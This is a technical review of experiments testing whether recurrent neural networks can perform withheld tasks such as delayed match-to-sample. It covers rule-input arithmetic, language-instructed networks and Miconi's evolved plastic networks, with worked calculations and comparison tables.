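Much of this work goes back to an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks in random order, using the ring-coded format. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. Delayed Go and Delayed Anti add a delay, so the network has to remember the direction. Other tasks involve choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Four are matching tasks: DMS, DNMS, DMC and DNMC, the non-matching version of DMC. The trained networks performed all 20 tasks well. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) later adapted these tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

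Yang and colleagues then tried to get the networks to perform a task without switching on its own rule input. Delayed Anti differs from Anti in the same way that Delayed Go differs from Go, so they used

b = b(Anti) + b(Delayed Go) − b(Go)

The networks performed Delayed Anti well with this input, but not with b(Anti) alone or with b(Anti) + b(Delayed Go). A similar sum worked for a task in which the network compares two stimuli across a delay while ignoring one of its two senses.

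The same arithmetic should also produce DMS:

b = b(DMC) + b(DNMS) − b(DNMC)

The networks could not perform DMS when given the combined input DMC + DNMS − DNMC. In this combination, DMC supplies the rule of responding to matches, and adding DNMS and subtracting DNMC should make the networks compare exact directions instead of categories.

DMS was one of the 20 training tasks, and the same networks performed it well with its own rule input, so this was not a failure on a held-out task. W and U already contained what DMS needs, but the networks did not make use of it when given the sum of other rules. Delayed Anti was also a training task, so the success of its sum doesn't show that a network could perform the task without training on it.

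#### Why the sum might fail for DMS

The experiment doesn't establish why the sum failed, so any explanation is conjecture. One clue comes from applying the same arithmetic to the correct answers instead of the rule inputs. If the stimulus in Delayed Anti is at 30°, the correct answers are 210° for Anti, 30° for Delayed Go and 30° for Go. The sum is 210 + 30 − 30 = 210°, which is correct. For the matching tasks, let 1 stand for responding and 0 for not responding:

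| Sample and test stimulus | DMC | DNMS | DNMC | DMC + DNMS − DNMC | Correct for DMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different directions, same category | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Different categories | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row goes wrong because DMC and DNMS both require a response there, while DMS does not. Blending the three behaviours would therefore give the wrong answer, although a blend gives the right one for Delayed Anti. This doesn't prove that the sum had to fail, because the network adds rule inputs, not answers. It could have represented "compare exact directions" and "respond to matches" separately and combined them correctly.

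If blending explains the errors, they should be concentrated in the middle row. A non-matching test in this experiment lies 95° from the sample on average, and each category covers 180°, so the test falls in the other category 95/180 = 53% of the time. The remaining 47% of non-matching trials, or about 24% of all trials, belong to the middle row. A network that failed only on those trials would score about 76%. Scoring the three rows separately would show whether the errors follow this pattern.

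Yang and colleagues withheld tasks in a different experiment. Networks that had trained on Go, Delayed Go and Anti learned Delayed Anti much faster than networks that had trained on three decision tasks. The first group could learn it even when only the weights from its new rule input could change. DMS was not one of the tasks they withheld this way.

### What networks reuse

Driscoll and colleagues looked for the parts of a network's activity that related tasks share. Within each period of a trial, such as the delay or the response, the inputs are constant apart from noise, so the network has one set of fixed points, which are states where its activity would stop changing. A dynamical motif is the pattern of movement around these points that carries out one step of a task. For example, the networks stored a direction using a ring of fixed points, with activity staying at the place on the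 ring that corresponded to the stimulus. They stored a category using only two fixed points.

The networks performed 15 tasks, and the search for motifs combined four methods:

1. For each period, a program searched for states that barely differ from the state one step later.
2. The experimenters blended the inputs of two tasks, using (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the fixed point nearest to the network's activity moved smoothly and kept the same stability, they counted the motif as shared. If it jumped or changed stability, they counted two different motifs, although another way of blending the inputs might have connected them.
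3. They measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in every period of every task. Periods that depended on the same units probably shared a motif.
4. They silenced groups of units and checked which tasks got worse.

The networks used the same ring to remember a direction in several tasks. When much larger networks without noise were trained on two tasks, they still used the same fixed points for both, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain the sharing.

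Four of the 15 tasks are matching tasks. One is a version of DMS in which the network responds immediately towards the second stimulus if it has the same direction as the first. In the "non-match" task, the network should respond only if the second stimulus is exactly *opposite* the first. This differs from DNMS, where two stimuli 90° apart would also call for a response. In the third task, the network responds if the stimuli belong to the same category, and in the fourth, it responds if they belong to different categories.

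The two category tasks shared motifs for processing and remembering the first stimulus. But in the match task and the opposite-direction task, the second-stimulus period had little in common with any other task. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that each of these tasks involves a comparison too distinctive for other tasks to reuse.

Yang and colleagues' sum may also have failed because the two kinds of memory differ. If their networks, too, stored only the category in DMC, then b(DMC) would push a network towards remembering the category without the exact direction, and subtracting b(DNMC) might not fully undo this.

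#### Training only the new rule input

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, their version of Delayed Anti. They then froze the networks and trained only the weights from a new rule input, with one weight for each unit. The networks learned MemoryAnti quickly. Earlier training on just two tasks worked about as well if one required responding in the opposite direction and the other required remembering a direction. When the earlier training included no opposite-direction task, learning was slow and varied between networks.

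The researchers chose MemoryAnti for this test because each of its periods shared a motif with some other task. When they withheld each of the 15 tasks in turn, earlier training initially helped the networks learn nearly all of them. But networks that could change only the rule input learned the match task and the opposite-direction task less well than networks trained on that task alone with all weights free to change. This happened even though the other three matching tasks had stayed in training.

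This experiment comes closest to withholding DMS from a network that receives no verbal description. It still measures learning rather than zero-shot performance, because the network received the correct DMS outputs while its new rule input was being trained.

#### Why a rule input may not be enough

The hand-built comparison network from the section on training shows how fixed weights can limit what an instruction achieves. With a remembered sample m and a test stimulus s, each 0 or 1, let x = m + s. The stimuli match if x is 0 or 2, and differ if x is 1. A rule input can add constants b₁ and b₂ to the two hidden units, so their total activity is

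S(x) = max(0, x − 1 + b₁) + max(0, 1 − x + b₂)

The network responds if S(x) is above a threshold, which the rule input can also shift. To perform DNMS, it would need S(1) above the threshold, and S(0) and S(2) at or below it. No rule input can achieve this, because the graph of S can only bend upwards, so S(1) is at most the average of S(0) and S(2).

Two more units solve the problem. Let h be the original total, S(x) with b₁ and b₂ at zero, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. The new units are

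g₁ = max(0, h − c₁)

g₂ = max(0, 1 − h − c₂)

and the network responds if g₁ + g₂ is above 0.5. With c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, the rule input silences g₂, so the network responds to matches. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, it silences g₁, so the network responds to non-matches. A network that trains on both tasks has a reason to develop both units, while one that trains only on matching does not.

The limit is less strict in larger networks. Some of Driscoll and colleagues' networks developed a new motif for responding in the opposite direction through the rule input alone. But the example shows why a withheld task can be easy or impossible to learn, depending on which related tasks were kept in the training set.

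### Instructions in words

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) gave their networks written instructions. A language model converted each sentence into a long list of numbers, and a trained layer reduced the list to 64 numbers. A recurrent network with 256 units received these 64 numbers throughout the trial. The 50 tasks included DMS, DNMS, DMC and DNMC, and the instructions for each task were worded in 15 different ways for training.

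In the main test, networks trained on 45 tasks and then attempted the other five. The table shows their average zero-shot accuracy on the withheld tasks:

| What identified the task | Zero-shot accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| An arbitrary rule vector | 39% |
| Instruction processed by GPT-2 | 57% |
| A list of which words the instruction contained | 64% |
| Instruction processed by the largest GPT-2 | 68% |
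| Instruction processed by SBERT | 79% |
| Instruction processed by a larger SBERT | 83% |
| A hand-coded description of how the tasks relate | 88% |

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. SBERT also learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. The larger SBERT did better than the largest GPT-2 even though it had about a fifth as many parameters, so the kind of training apparently mattered more than size. These models are small and old by current standards, and the ranking may not apply to newer ones.

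An arbitrary rule vector contains no information about a withheld task, so the 39% comes from behaviors that suit many tasks, such as waiting for the signal to respond. Such behaviors can be enough for a network to do well on a new task. One of Yang and colleagues' networks, which learned its tasks in sequence, already did well on three decision tasks before it had trained on them.

Riveland and Pouget also tested networks on one withheld task while giving them the instructions for another. Accuracy fell most for the networks that had done best, which is good evidence that these networks were using the meaning of the instructions. When Riveland and Pouget built a withheld task's rule vector by adding and subtracting the vectors of related tasks, as Yang and colleagues had done, average accuracy rose from 39% to 60%. Unlike Yang and colleagues' networks, these had not trained on the tasks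 that the sums were meant to produce.

A network can perform worse when it misreads an instruction than when it has none. In one withheld task, the network had to choose the weaker of two stimuli in one sensory modality and ignore the other modality. The network with the larger SBERT scored 82%, but the one with the largest GPT-2 scored 6%, below the 22% from an arbitrary rule vector. The GPT-2 network's activity did not properly separate tasks that call for the weaker stimulus from tasks that call for the stronger one, so it probably chose the stronger one on most trials. A network that confused DMS with DNMS in the same way would score close to zero on DMS, even if it compared the stimuli perfectly.

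Riveland and Pouget measured this kind of separation by training a classifier on the network's activity to distinguish one pair of tasks, then testing it on another pair that differed in the same way. Withheld tasks with better classifier scores tended to have higher zero-shot accuracy (correlation 0.61).

#### What the average implies for DMS

The 83% is an average over all 50 tasks, not the score for DMS. The best networks performed more than 20 of the tasks almost perfectly, so their average on the rest must have been roughly 70%. The matching tasks are among the 30 whose instructions contain a condition, such as responding only if the stimuli match. Networks given written instructions did worse on these 30 than on the tasks with simple commands, so their score on DMS may well have been below 83%.

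A single unit provides some direct evidence about DMS. Although the network had never trained on DMS, the unit was most active in that task when the two directions were close together, as it was in DMC. In DNMS and DNMC, it was more active when they were far apart. This suggests that the instruction reached the part of the network that compares the stimuli, but one unit's activity can't show how often the network responded correctly.

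When DMS is withheld but DMC stays in training, the network can also get a fairly good score by treating DMS as DMC. In Riveland and Pouget's version, half of the trials match, and two identical directions always share a category, so the network would get all of these right. On the other half, the test stimulus lies between 36° and 108° from the sample, or 72° on average. It therefore falls in the other category 72/180 = 40% of the time, and only then would the network correctly withhold its response. Its total score would be

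0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

A score of 70% on withheld DMS could therefore mean that the network followed the part of the instruction about matching but never compared exact directions. Non-matching tests that share the sample's category would reveal this, because the network would get them all wrong.

Riveland and Pouget's harder test withheld four to six tasks of the same family from training. Average accuracy was 71% with the larger SBERT and 72% with the hand-coded description. The matching family has only four tasks, so withholding it this way would leave no matching task in training. The network could still learn to compare stimuli across a delay, because other tasks require it to respond only if one stimulus is stronger or longer than another.

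Although the recurrent network was not trained on the withheld task, the language model, SBERT, had presumably learned from ordinary text how "same" differs from "different". The experiment therefore tests whether the network can connect that distinction to skills it learned in training, not whether it can learn the idea of matching on its own.

#### Passing an instruction to another network

In another experiment, Riveland and Pouget withheld the instruction and froze all the weights. They used the network's errors to adjust the 64 numbers that normally carry the instruction, until the network performed the task. A second recurrent network then translated the resulting activity into a sentence. A partner network that had not trained on the tasks scored 78% when given these sentences, but only 28% when given the 64 numbers directly.

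The two networks had the same design, but their weights differed, so the same numbers had different effects. A rule input that works in one trained network is therefore unlikely to work in another. An experimenter testing several networks has to find a new rule input for each one, whereas a written instruction can stay the same.

### Inferring the task from examples

An instruction can also change a network's weights during the trial instead of adding a constant input to its units. In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024) used a small network to strengthen or weaken groups of connections in a larger one. They trained both on three tasks, then froze the larger network and retrained the smaller one on MemoryAnti. This worked more reliably than retraining the input weights of an ordinary network, even though that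 network had more weights to adjust.

Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, divided the work between a system that infers *what* the network should be doing and a recurrent network that knows *how* to do it. The inference system treats each task as a sequence of stages, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding in the opposite direction. The recurrent network has separate weights W_z for each stage z. At every moment, its recurrent weights are

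W = Σ p(z) W_z

where p(z) is the probability the inference system gives to stage z. If it gives 90% to the memory stage and 10% to the stimulus stage, for example, W is 0.9 times the memory weights plus 0.1 times the stimulus weights. A new task can then be a new sequence of familiar stages.

The withheld task was again MemoryAnti, a memory-guided response. The network had already been trained on a version without the delay, and on remembering a direction and responding towards it, so its training had covered every stage of the new task. Shan and colleagues then froze the recurrent network and trained the inference system on the new sequence, using trials that included the correct responses. Accuracy reached about 83% after 40 trials. Three other systems, which could change all their weights, reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

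This 83% measures fast learning from correct answers, whereas Riveland and Pouget measured their 83% before any feedback. It is also weak evidence about performance on DMS, because none of Shan and colleagues' six tasks requires comparing a new stimulus with a remembered one. The inference system can recognise an unfamiliar stage, but the recurrent network would presumably still have to learn new weights for the comparison.

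### How the tests compare

| Study | Withheld task | Close relatives in training | Help at test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, sums of rules | None | All, including the target task | Known rule inputs, added and subtracted | Delayed Anti worked, DMS failed |
| Yang and colleagues, later training | Delayed Anti | Go, Delayed Go, Anti | Correct outputs, used to train the rule input | Learned |
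| Driscoll and colleagues | Each of 15 tasks in turn, including a version of DMS | For DMS, three other matching tasks | Correct outputs, used to train the rule input | DMS learned less well than with all weights free |
| Riveland and Pouget, main test | 5 of 50 tasks at a time | Could include other matching tasks | Written instruction | 83% on average, before feedback |
| Riveland and Pouget, harder test | 4–6 tasks from one family | Few or none from that family | Written instruction | 71% on average, before feedback |
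| Costacurta and colleagues | MemoryAnti | Three tasks with the same steps | Correct outputs, used to retrain the smaller network | More reliable than an ordinary network |
| Shan and colleagues | MemoryAnti | Three tasks with the same stages | 40 trials with correct outputs | About 83% |

Four of the five studies demonstrated reuse with a task that requires a delayed response in the opposite direction. This task suits the purpose because a network can learn to remember a direction in one task and to reverse it in another. The network never has to compare the direction with a second stimulus, so success on this task is weak evidence that the same method would work for DMS.

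The scores also have different baselines. Driscoll and colleagues count a response as correct if it is within 18° of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would score 10% on MemoryAnti. On DMS, a network that never responds scores 50%. A score of 60% would therefore show that a network had learned a good deal about MemoryAnti but very little about DMS.

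## Withholding the task from networks that learn by their own plasticity

A network with no rule input can still learn its task from feedback. In work that first appeared in 2021 and was published in 2023, Miconi evolved networks that do this by changing their own connections, and he excluded DMS from the evolutionary process. In the test, the networks receive the two stimuli and a signal of whether each response was correct. Driscoll and colleagues gave their networks more help, because an optimiser used the correct outputs to train the new rule input.

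The experiment uses three of Miconi's four nested loops:

1. A trial lasts 1,000 milliseconds, and the network has to respond between 500 and 700 milliseconds.
2. A task lasts 400 trials, during which rewards change the plastic weights. These 400 trials are the network's whole lifetime.
3. Simulated evolution lasts 1,000 generations, each with 500 networks.

Each generation consists of mutated copies of one candidate genome, which lists the starting weights and how easily each can change. Each copy produces a network that spends its lifetime on one task, and the candidate then moves towards the mutations that went with better scores. Networks do not pass on what they learn. Miconi used evolution because a lifetime takes 20,000 time steps, too many for backpropagation through time.

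### How reward changes a connection

In slightly simplified form, the network's activity follows

x(t+1) = (1 − a) x(t) + a [(W + Π ⊙ P) r(t) + u(t)] + Δ(t)

r(t) = tanh(x(t))

The network has 75 neurons. The list x(t) gives their internal states, and r(t) gives their outputs, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. The input u(t) carries the stimuli and the feedback, and the constant a sets how quickly the states change.

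W contains the innate weights and P the plastic weights, which start at zero. Π contains the plasticity coefficients, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The connection from neuron j to neuron i has a total strength of W_ij + Π_ij P_ij. W and Π come from the genome and stay fixed for life, so only P changes as the network learns.

The last term, Δ(t), consists of random nudges to the neurons' states. They come at unpredictable moments and are equally likely to be upward or downward. Each connection keeps a record of the nudges, called an eligibility trace:

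E_ij(t) = λ E_ij(t−1) + Δ_i(t) r_j(t)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. The trace grows most when neuron i receives a nudge while neuron j is active. When the reward signal R arrives, the plastic weight changes by

change in P_ij = η R E_ij

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a connection has an innate weight of 0.30 and a plasticity coefficient of 0.47, and P_ij, its learned part, is still 0. The other numbers in this example are invented. Neuron i receives a nudge of +0.5 while neuron j outputs 0.8, so the trace becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When the reward comes ten steps later, with λ at 0.95, the trace has faded to 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.24. If R is 1 for a correct response and η is 0.01, P_ij rises to 0.0024, and the total strength of the connection rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.47 × 0.0024 = 0.3011. If the response had been wrong and R were −1, the connection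 would have weakened by the same amount.

This method is node perturbation. The network's activity in effect varies slightly at random, and if a reward follows, the network strengthens whatever made those variations more likely. If the reward were the same on every trial, the weight changes would cancel out on average. A connection changes consistently only if nudging its target neuron affects how often the response is correct.

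Learning this way is slow. Suppose the network is right 60% of the time after an upward nudge to neuron i and 50% of the time after a downward one. The average value of R is then 0.2 after an upward nudge and 0 after a downward one, so P_ij rises by an average of ½ × 0.2 × 0.0024 = 0.00024 per trial. The actual change on each trial is ten times as large and almost as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. The useful change grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the random drift grows with the square root of that number, so the two become equal only after about 100 trials. Evolution can help by giving the network starting weights that make small changes more useful.

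### Fourteen tasks that need no comparison

All of Miconi's tasks present two binary stimuli in turn and require a binary response. There are 16 possible tasks of this kind. Miconi used 14 for evolution and withheld the other two, DMS and DNMS.

DNMS has the same answers as DMS with 0 and 1 exchanged. If it had stayed in the set, evolution would have favoured networks that could compare the two stimuli, and a network could then have learned DMS just by reversing its responses. Removing DNMS makes the test stricter than Driscoll and colleagues' test of DMS, where three other matching tasks stayed in training.

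A network can solve each of the remaining 14 tasks with a single weighted sum and a threshold, without comparing the two stimuli. This kind of rule scores at most 75% on DMS. The table groups the tasks by the pairs for which the correct response is 1.

| Pairs with the answer 1 | Number of tasks | Example | A rule that solves the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or all four | 2 | Always respond 0 | 0 > 1 |
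| One | 4 | Only 1 then 0 | sample − test > 0.5 |
| Three | 4 | All except 1 then 0 | test − sample > −0.5 |
| Two with the same sample or the same test | 4 | Sample is 1 | sample > 0.5 |
| Two with nothing in common | 2 | DMS and DNMS | None |

Any task in the second row can be solved by giving each stimulus a weight of 1 if it is 1 in the chosen pair and −1 if it is 0. The chosen pair's total is then the number of 1s in it, and every other pair's total is at least 1 lower, so a threshold 0.5 below the chosen pair's total separates them. Reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold gives the rules for the third row. The tasks in the fourth row depend on only one stimulus. The first four rows contain 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 tasks, and the last row contains the two that no single threshold can solve.

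Evolution favoured memory, because ten of the 14 tasks require the sample: the eight in the second and third rows and two in the fourth. It also favoured the parts of a comparison. One task requires a response only to 1 followed by 1, and another only to 0 followed by 0. The hand-built comparison network consists of a detector for each of these sequences and a readout that adds their outputs. An evolved network that could learn either task quickly might already have something like both detectors, and would then need to learn only that both should produce the same response. This is a conjecture about how the networks succeed, but it shows that DMS can be absent from evolution while most of what it requires is present.

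### What the evolved networks learned

Miconi ran the experiment six times. At generation 0, the networks did poorly and barely improved over their 400 trials. After evolution, the networks started DMS without knowing the rule and learned it from the rewards. Evolution had therefore produced the ability to learn the withheld task while selecting only for the other 14 tasks.

In one typical run, evolution made some connections more plastic and others less. The plasticity coefficients all started at 0.5 and ended between 0 and 1.83, with a median of 0.47. The innate weights changed more, and their median size rose from 0.11 to 0.30. Miconi saw no obvious pattern in either.

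The learned changes were small compared with the innate weights. After the network had learned DMS, its plastic weights were all between −0.11 and 0.11. At the median plasticity of 0.47, a plastic weight of 0.11 changes a connection's strength by only 0.47 × 0.11 = 0.05, about a sixth of a typical innate weight. Small changes can add up across a neuron's many inputs, but learning seems to have adjusted a network that was already close to what the task needed.

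#### A match signal before the rule

To find out what the evolved networks already contained, Miconi tried to decode from their activity whether the two stimuli matched. He ran the same trial 250 times in parallel and averaged the activity from 125 runs to get one typical pattern for matching trials and another for non-matching trials. He then checked which pattern the activity in each of the other 125 runs resembled more. He did this for every pair of moments in the trial, which also showed whether a pattern from one moment could identify a match at another.

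At generation 0, the networks' activity did not reliably show whether the stimuli matched at any point in the trial. After 1,000 generations it did, even on the first DMS trial, before the network had received any feedback on the task. By the last trial, the signal had become more stable around the time of the response, so the activity pattern that distinguished matches from non-matches at one moment in that period also distinguished them at the others.

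This decoder can succeed only if some neurons respond to particular combinations of stimuli, as the two detectors in the hand-built network do. It isn't enough for the network to remember both stimuli. Suppose a neuron's activity rises by 2 if the sample is 1 and by 3 if the test is 1. Its activity is then 0 or 5 on matching trials and 2 or 3 on non-matching trials. Both averages are 2.5, so the two typical patterns are identical and the decoder has to guess. With a single detector, the decoder could get at most three of the four pairs right.

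Miconi also decoded each stimulus separately. Even the networks at generation 0 carried some information about each one, though only briefly. In the evolved networks, 400 trials of DMS did not strengthen this information during the response period and may have weakened it slightly. That makes sense, because by then only the relationship between the stimuli matters.

Evolution probably produced the match signal, and plasticity connected it to the response. The decoding doesn't prove this, since a network can contain information it never uses. Miconi could have checked by disrupting the signal in a network that had already learned the task.

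### What the controls rule out

Miconi also removed parts of the system to see whether it could still learn.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No plastic weights | Learned neither the training tasks nor the withheld task |
| No plastic weights, but 150 neurons instead of 75 | The same |
| Plastic weights only among ten neurons | Learned both, but less efficiently and with more noise |
| Plastic weights only between the two response neurons | No better than chance on the withheld task |
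| One lifetime of 1,000 tasks instead of evolution | Did poorly, and stayed at chance on DMS |

Without plastic weights, a network has to hold both the rule, as Wang and colleagues' networks do, and the current trial's stimuli in its activity. Miconi argues that this was too much for such simple networks.

Plastic weights also give a network much more storage. A network of 75 neurons has 75 × 75 = 5,625 connections, each with a plastic weight, in addition to its 75 activities. The version with only ten plastic neurons tests whether this extra storage explains the result. It stores 100 plastic weights and 75 activities, or 175 numbers, while the larger network without plasticity stores 150. The version with ten plastic neurons learned and the larger network did not, so capacity alone is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because Miconi tripled the starting plasticity coefficients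 in the version with ten plastic neurons.

The two experiments without plasticity withheld NAND instead of DMS. In NAND, the answer is 0 only if both stimuli are 1. It is easier than DMS, which should have helped these networks. But Miconi withheld only NAND and its mirror image, so the training set now included DMS and DNMS, which made it harder. It would have been a cleaner control to withhold DMS here too.

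These failures show only that evolution didn't find a solution without plasticity in 1,000 generations, not that none exists. Other architectures may not need plastic weights. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) added plastic weights to Transformers and found that they improved recall of a five-item sequence after a 20-step delay. On a task that required associating cues with rewards, the version without plasticity had the lowest average error, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A Transformer already has a record of earlier inputs, so plastic weights may often add little.

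#### One long lifetime

The long-lifetime control tests whether evolution is necessary. An ordinary network in Miconi's experiment is given only one task, so an unevolved network might learn to learn if it lived longer. Miconi gave unevolved networks 1,000 tasks in a row without resetting their plastic weights. The networks could learn as usual during each test on DMS, but he then restored their weights from before the test, so DMS was always new to them. They never performed above chance on DMS.

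However, evolution used 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 lifetimes, or 200 million trials, while the long lifetime had 400,000 trials at 400 per task, one five-hundredth as many. The result also depends on the learning rule. Goudar and colleagues' networks also started from random weights and learned to learn within a single long series of problems, but an optimiser calculated their weight changes. Miconi's control therefore shows that node perturbation from a random start is not enough at this scale, but not that a network needs an evolved start to become a better learner.

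A better local rule may be enough for some tasks. In van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte, in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, a 2024 paper, the network uses no evolution. Each memory cell has a gate, k, that mixes its old value with new input:

new memory = k × old memory + (1 − k) × new input

The cell keeps its memory when k is close to 1 and replaces it when k is close to 0. To learn, the network sends a signal back from the chosen action to mark the connections that contributed to it, rather than trying small random changes. The marked connections then change according to a second signal, shared across the whole network, that indicates whether the reward was better or worse than expected.

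With this rule, the network learned to remember where a light had appeared and look towards or away from it. It also learned to clear its memory after each trial. In a separate experiment, it learned to choose between two options whose reward probabilities sometimes switched, and could then adapt to new cases. Van den Berg and colleagues did not withhold a task with a different rule, so their results don't show whether the network could have learned DMS as Miconi's network did.

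### A new rule, or four new answers?

Unlike most of the networks in the previous section, Miconi's networks acquired a withheld task with no instruction, no correct outputs and no outside optimiser. They needed feedback over many trials, so their performance was not zero-shot. They were also not especially fast, as they had 400 trials, about 100 for each pair, while an ideal learner would need only about eight in total.

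The most serious limit is the small number of possible trials. Once the network has received feedback on all four pairs, no new pairs are left to test the rule. If evolution had produced a network with a separate detector for each pair, that network could learn any of the 16 tasks, including DMS, by connecting each detector to the right response. It would master DMS without representing sameness in general.

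Some of Miconi's own results suggest that the networks were not quite so neutral. He repeated the experiment with three other withheld tasks, each withheld along with its mirror image: NAND, reporting the first stimulus, and responding only to 1 followed by 0. The networks learned all three much more easily than DMS, and sometimes did better on the withheld task than on the tasks used in evolution. A network with four equally good detectors should learn all 16 tasks equally easily. Tasks that a single threshold can solve were apparently easier for the evolved networks to learn, which makes their success on DMS more impressive, although DMS still only required them to assign four answers.

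Miconi grants that this may be only "learning to memorize", but he considers the difference from learning to learn mostly one of degree, since each trial still requires the network to take in something unpredictable and use it. He also describes how the tasks could be extended so that a trial shows two new symbols, then the correct response to each, and then one of the symbols again, for which the network must give the correct response.

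The reply fairly describes how the tasks are built, and the extension would use the same three loops, but it's unclear whether the networks would succeed at it. With many possible stimuli, a network can't have a detector for every pair, so the solution that works for binary stimuli might not work. The delay is also short, because both stimuli have to appear before the response period begins at 500 milliseconds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long the networks can remember a sample.

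Miconi also names two simplifications in the learning process. The experimenter supplies the reward signal R directly to the connections, and the random nudges come at a fixed rate, whereas a brain may control both. The genome improves from generation to generation, but each network does only one task in its life, so the experiment can't show whether experience with one task helps with the next.

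### Other ways to evolve a learner

Evolution can also prepare a network for ordinary gradient descent. One algorithm trains every network briefly, selects those that do best afterwards, and lets them pass on only the weights they had before training. On a task that required linking items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this reduced the training a network needed from 1,597 rounds to 148. Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than unevolved ones, so testing them only then would not have revealed the benefit.

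Evolution clearly improved the starting point for learning here, but the task was the same throughout, so the networks may have become prepared for that task alone. The saving also leaves out the training done during evolution, which took about 40 million rounds, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 rounds for each network.

Biologists call the influence of lifetime learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. Learning can lead selection to keep a partly useful genome, and over generations, abilities that individuals once had to learn may become innate. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), which compares several ways of dividing weights between evolution and learning, cautions that dividing them doesn't by itself demonstrate the effect. The same caution applies to Miconi's experiment. The match signal on the first DMS trial can't be an innate version of something earlier generations learned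 from DMS, because none of them had done it. At most, it could have come from what they learned in the other 14 tasks.

Other researchers have changed what evolution controls. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) keeps a standard reward-driven learning rule fixed and evolves the network's structure around it. As in Miconi's experiment, the reward acts directly on the plastic connections, and the method does well at controlling continuous movement. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier work by Najarro and Risi, who instead evolved the learning rules and started the networks with random weights. These networks learned to control a walking body and could adapt to damage not encountered during evolution. The same paper also describes networks by Pedersen and colleagues that learn from rewards in environments with different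 numbers of inputs and outputs. That flexibility would be useful for a broader held-out test, since Miconi's tasks all have the same two inputs and one response.

Yu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *IP2-RSNN*, trained spiking networks on 1,000 problems in a row from a family they call DMS. The networks solved every problem and needed less and less training, whereas ordinary spiking networks failed on many and did not speed up. This result is less similar to Miconi's than the name DMS suggests. Each trial consists of one stimulus, a one-second delay and a response, with no test stimulus to compare, so the problems are closer to Goudar and colleagues' than to DMS as defined here. The networks also trained on problems from this family from the start, so no task was withheld. Finally, Yu and colleagues chose by hand which properties of the cells could learn in each family, whereas Miconi left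 a comparable choice to evolution.

### New stimuli in every lifetime

Miconi himself gave the most direct response to the problem of binary stimuli. In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2025), he and Kay trained plastic recurrent networks to learn the order of a list. For each list, the program generates new random stimuli, each a string of 15 binary values. On every trial the network sees two items and must choose the higher-ranked one. The first 20 trials show only neighbours in the list, such as A with B or B with C. The next ten can show any pair, so the network has to infer, for example, that B ranks above E.

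The design differs from the 2023 experiment in two other ways. The network produces the signal that controls its own plasticity instead of receiving it from the experimenter, and a list takes only 30 trials of four time steps each, which is short enough for gradient descent to replace evolution. After 30,000 lists, almost all of the 30 trained networks could infer the order of items they had never seen together.

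Miconi and Kay then tested the network on a task that had not been part of training. The network first learned two separate lists, A to D and E to H. It then had four linking trials with D and E, which showed that D ranks higher, and had to choose between items from different lists. A network might give the items in both lists the same ranks, say 3, 2, 1 and 0. C would then have a rank of 1 and E a rank of 3, so the network would wrongly choose E over C. Raising only D's rank after the linking trials would not correct this error. The network also has to raise the ranks of A, B and C, though none of them appears in those trials.

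The successful networks solved this by reactivating items from earlier trials in an altered form, so that feedback about D could also change the ranks of items that had appeared with it. Networks that didn't do this could learn a single list but couldn't link two. In a control, the network saw E and F instead of the linking pair, and it then did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E. The control had only one such trial, versus four in the main test, but the errors are what one would expect if the network had kept two separate lists.

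Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, obtained similar results with simpler networks that have no recurrent connections. A second, smaller network receives the feedback and produces a signal, m, that controls learning. Each plastic weight changes by

η × m × (activity of the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

in addition to a gradual decay. Because m is the network's own output, it can change with circumstances. When the same pair appeared many times in a row, the signal became weaker, and the repetition did not disrupt what the network had already learned.

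The table shows accuracy on pairs that the network had to infer, with chance at 50%. All the networks had trained on ordering single lists, but none on linking. MAML is a widely used method that trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent.

| System | Ordering one list | Linking two lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two learning signals | 98.6% | 97.6% |
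| One learning signal | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Plastic weights without a learning signal | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| MAML | 69.7% | 62.1% |

These networks had to apply a learned relationship to stimuli that were new in every lifetime, so they could not have relied on detectors for particular pairs. This makes the evidence much stronger than Miconi's result with DMS in that respect. But it is weaker in another, because linking requires the same judgement as training. The network still chooses the higher-ranked item, and only the order in which it meets the pairs is new, whereas the withheld task in Miconi's experiment had its own set of correct answers.

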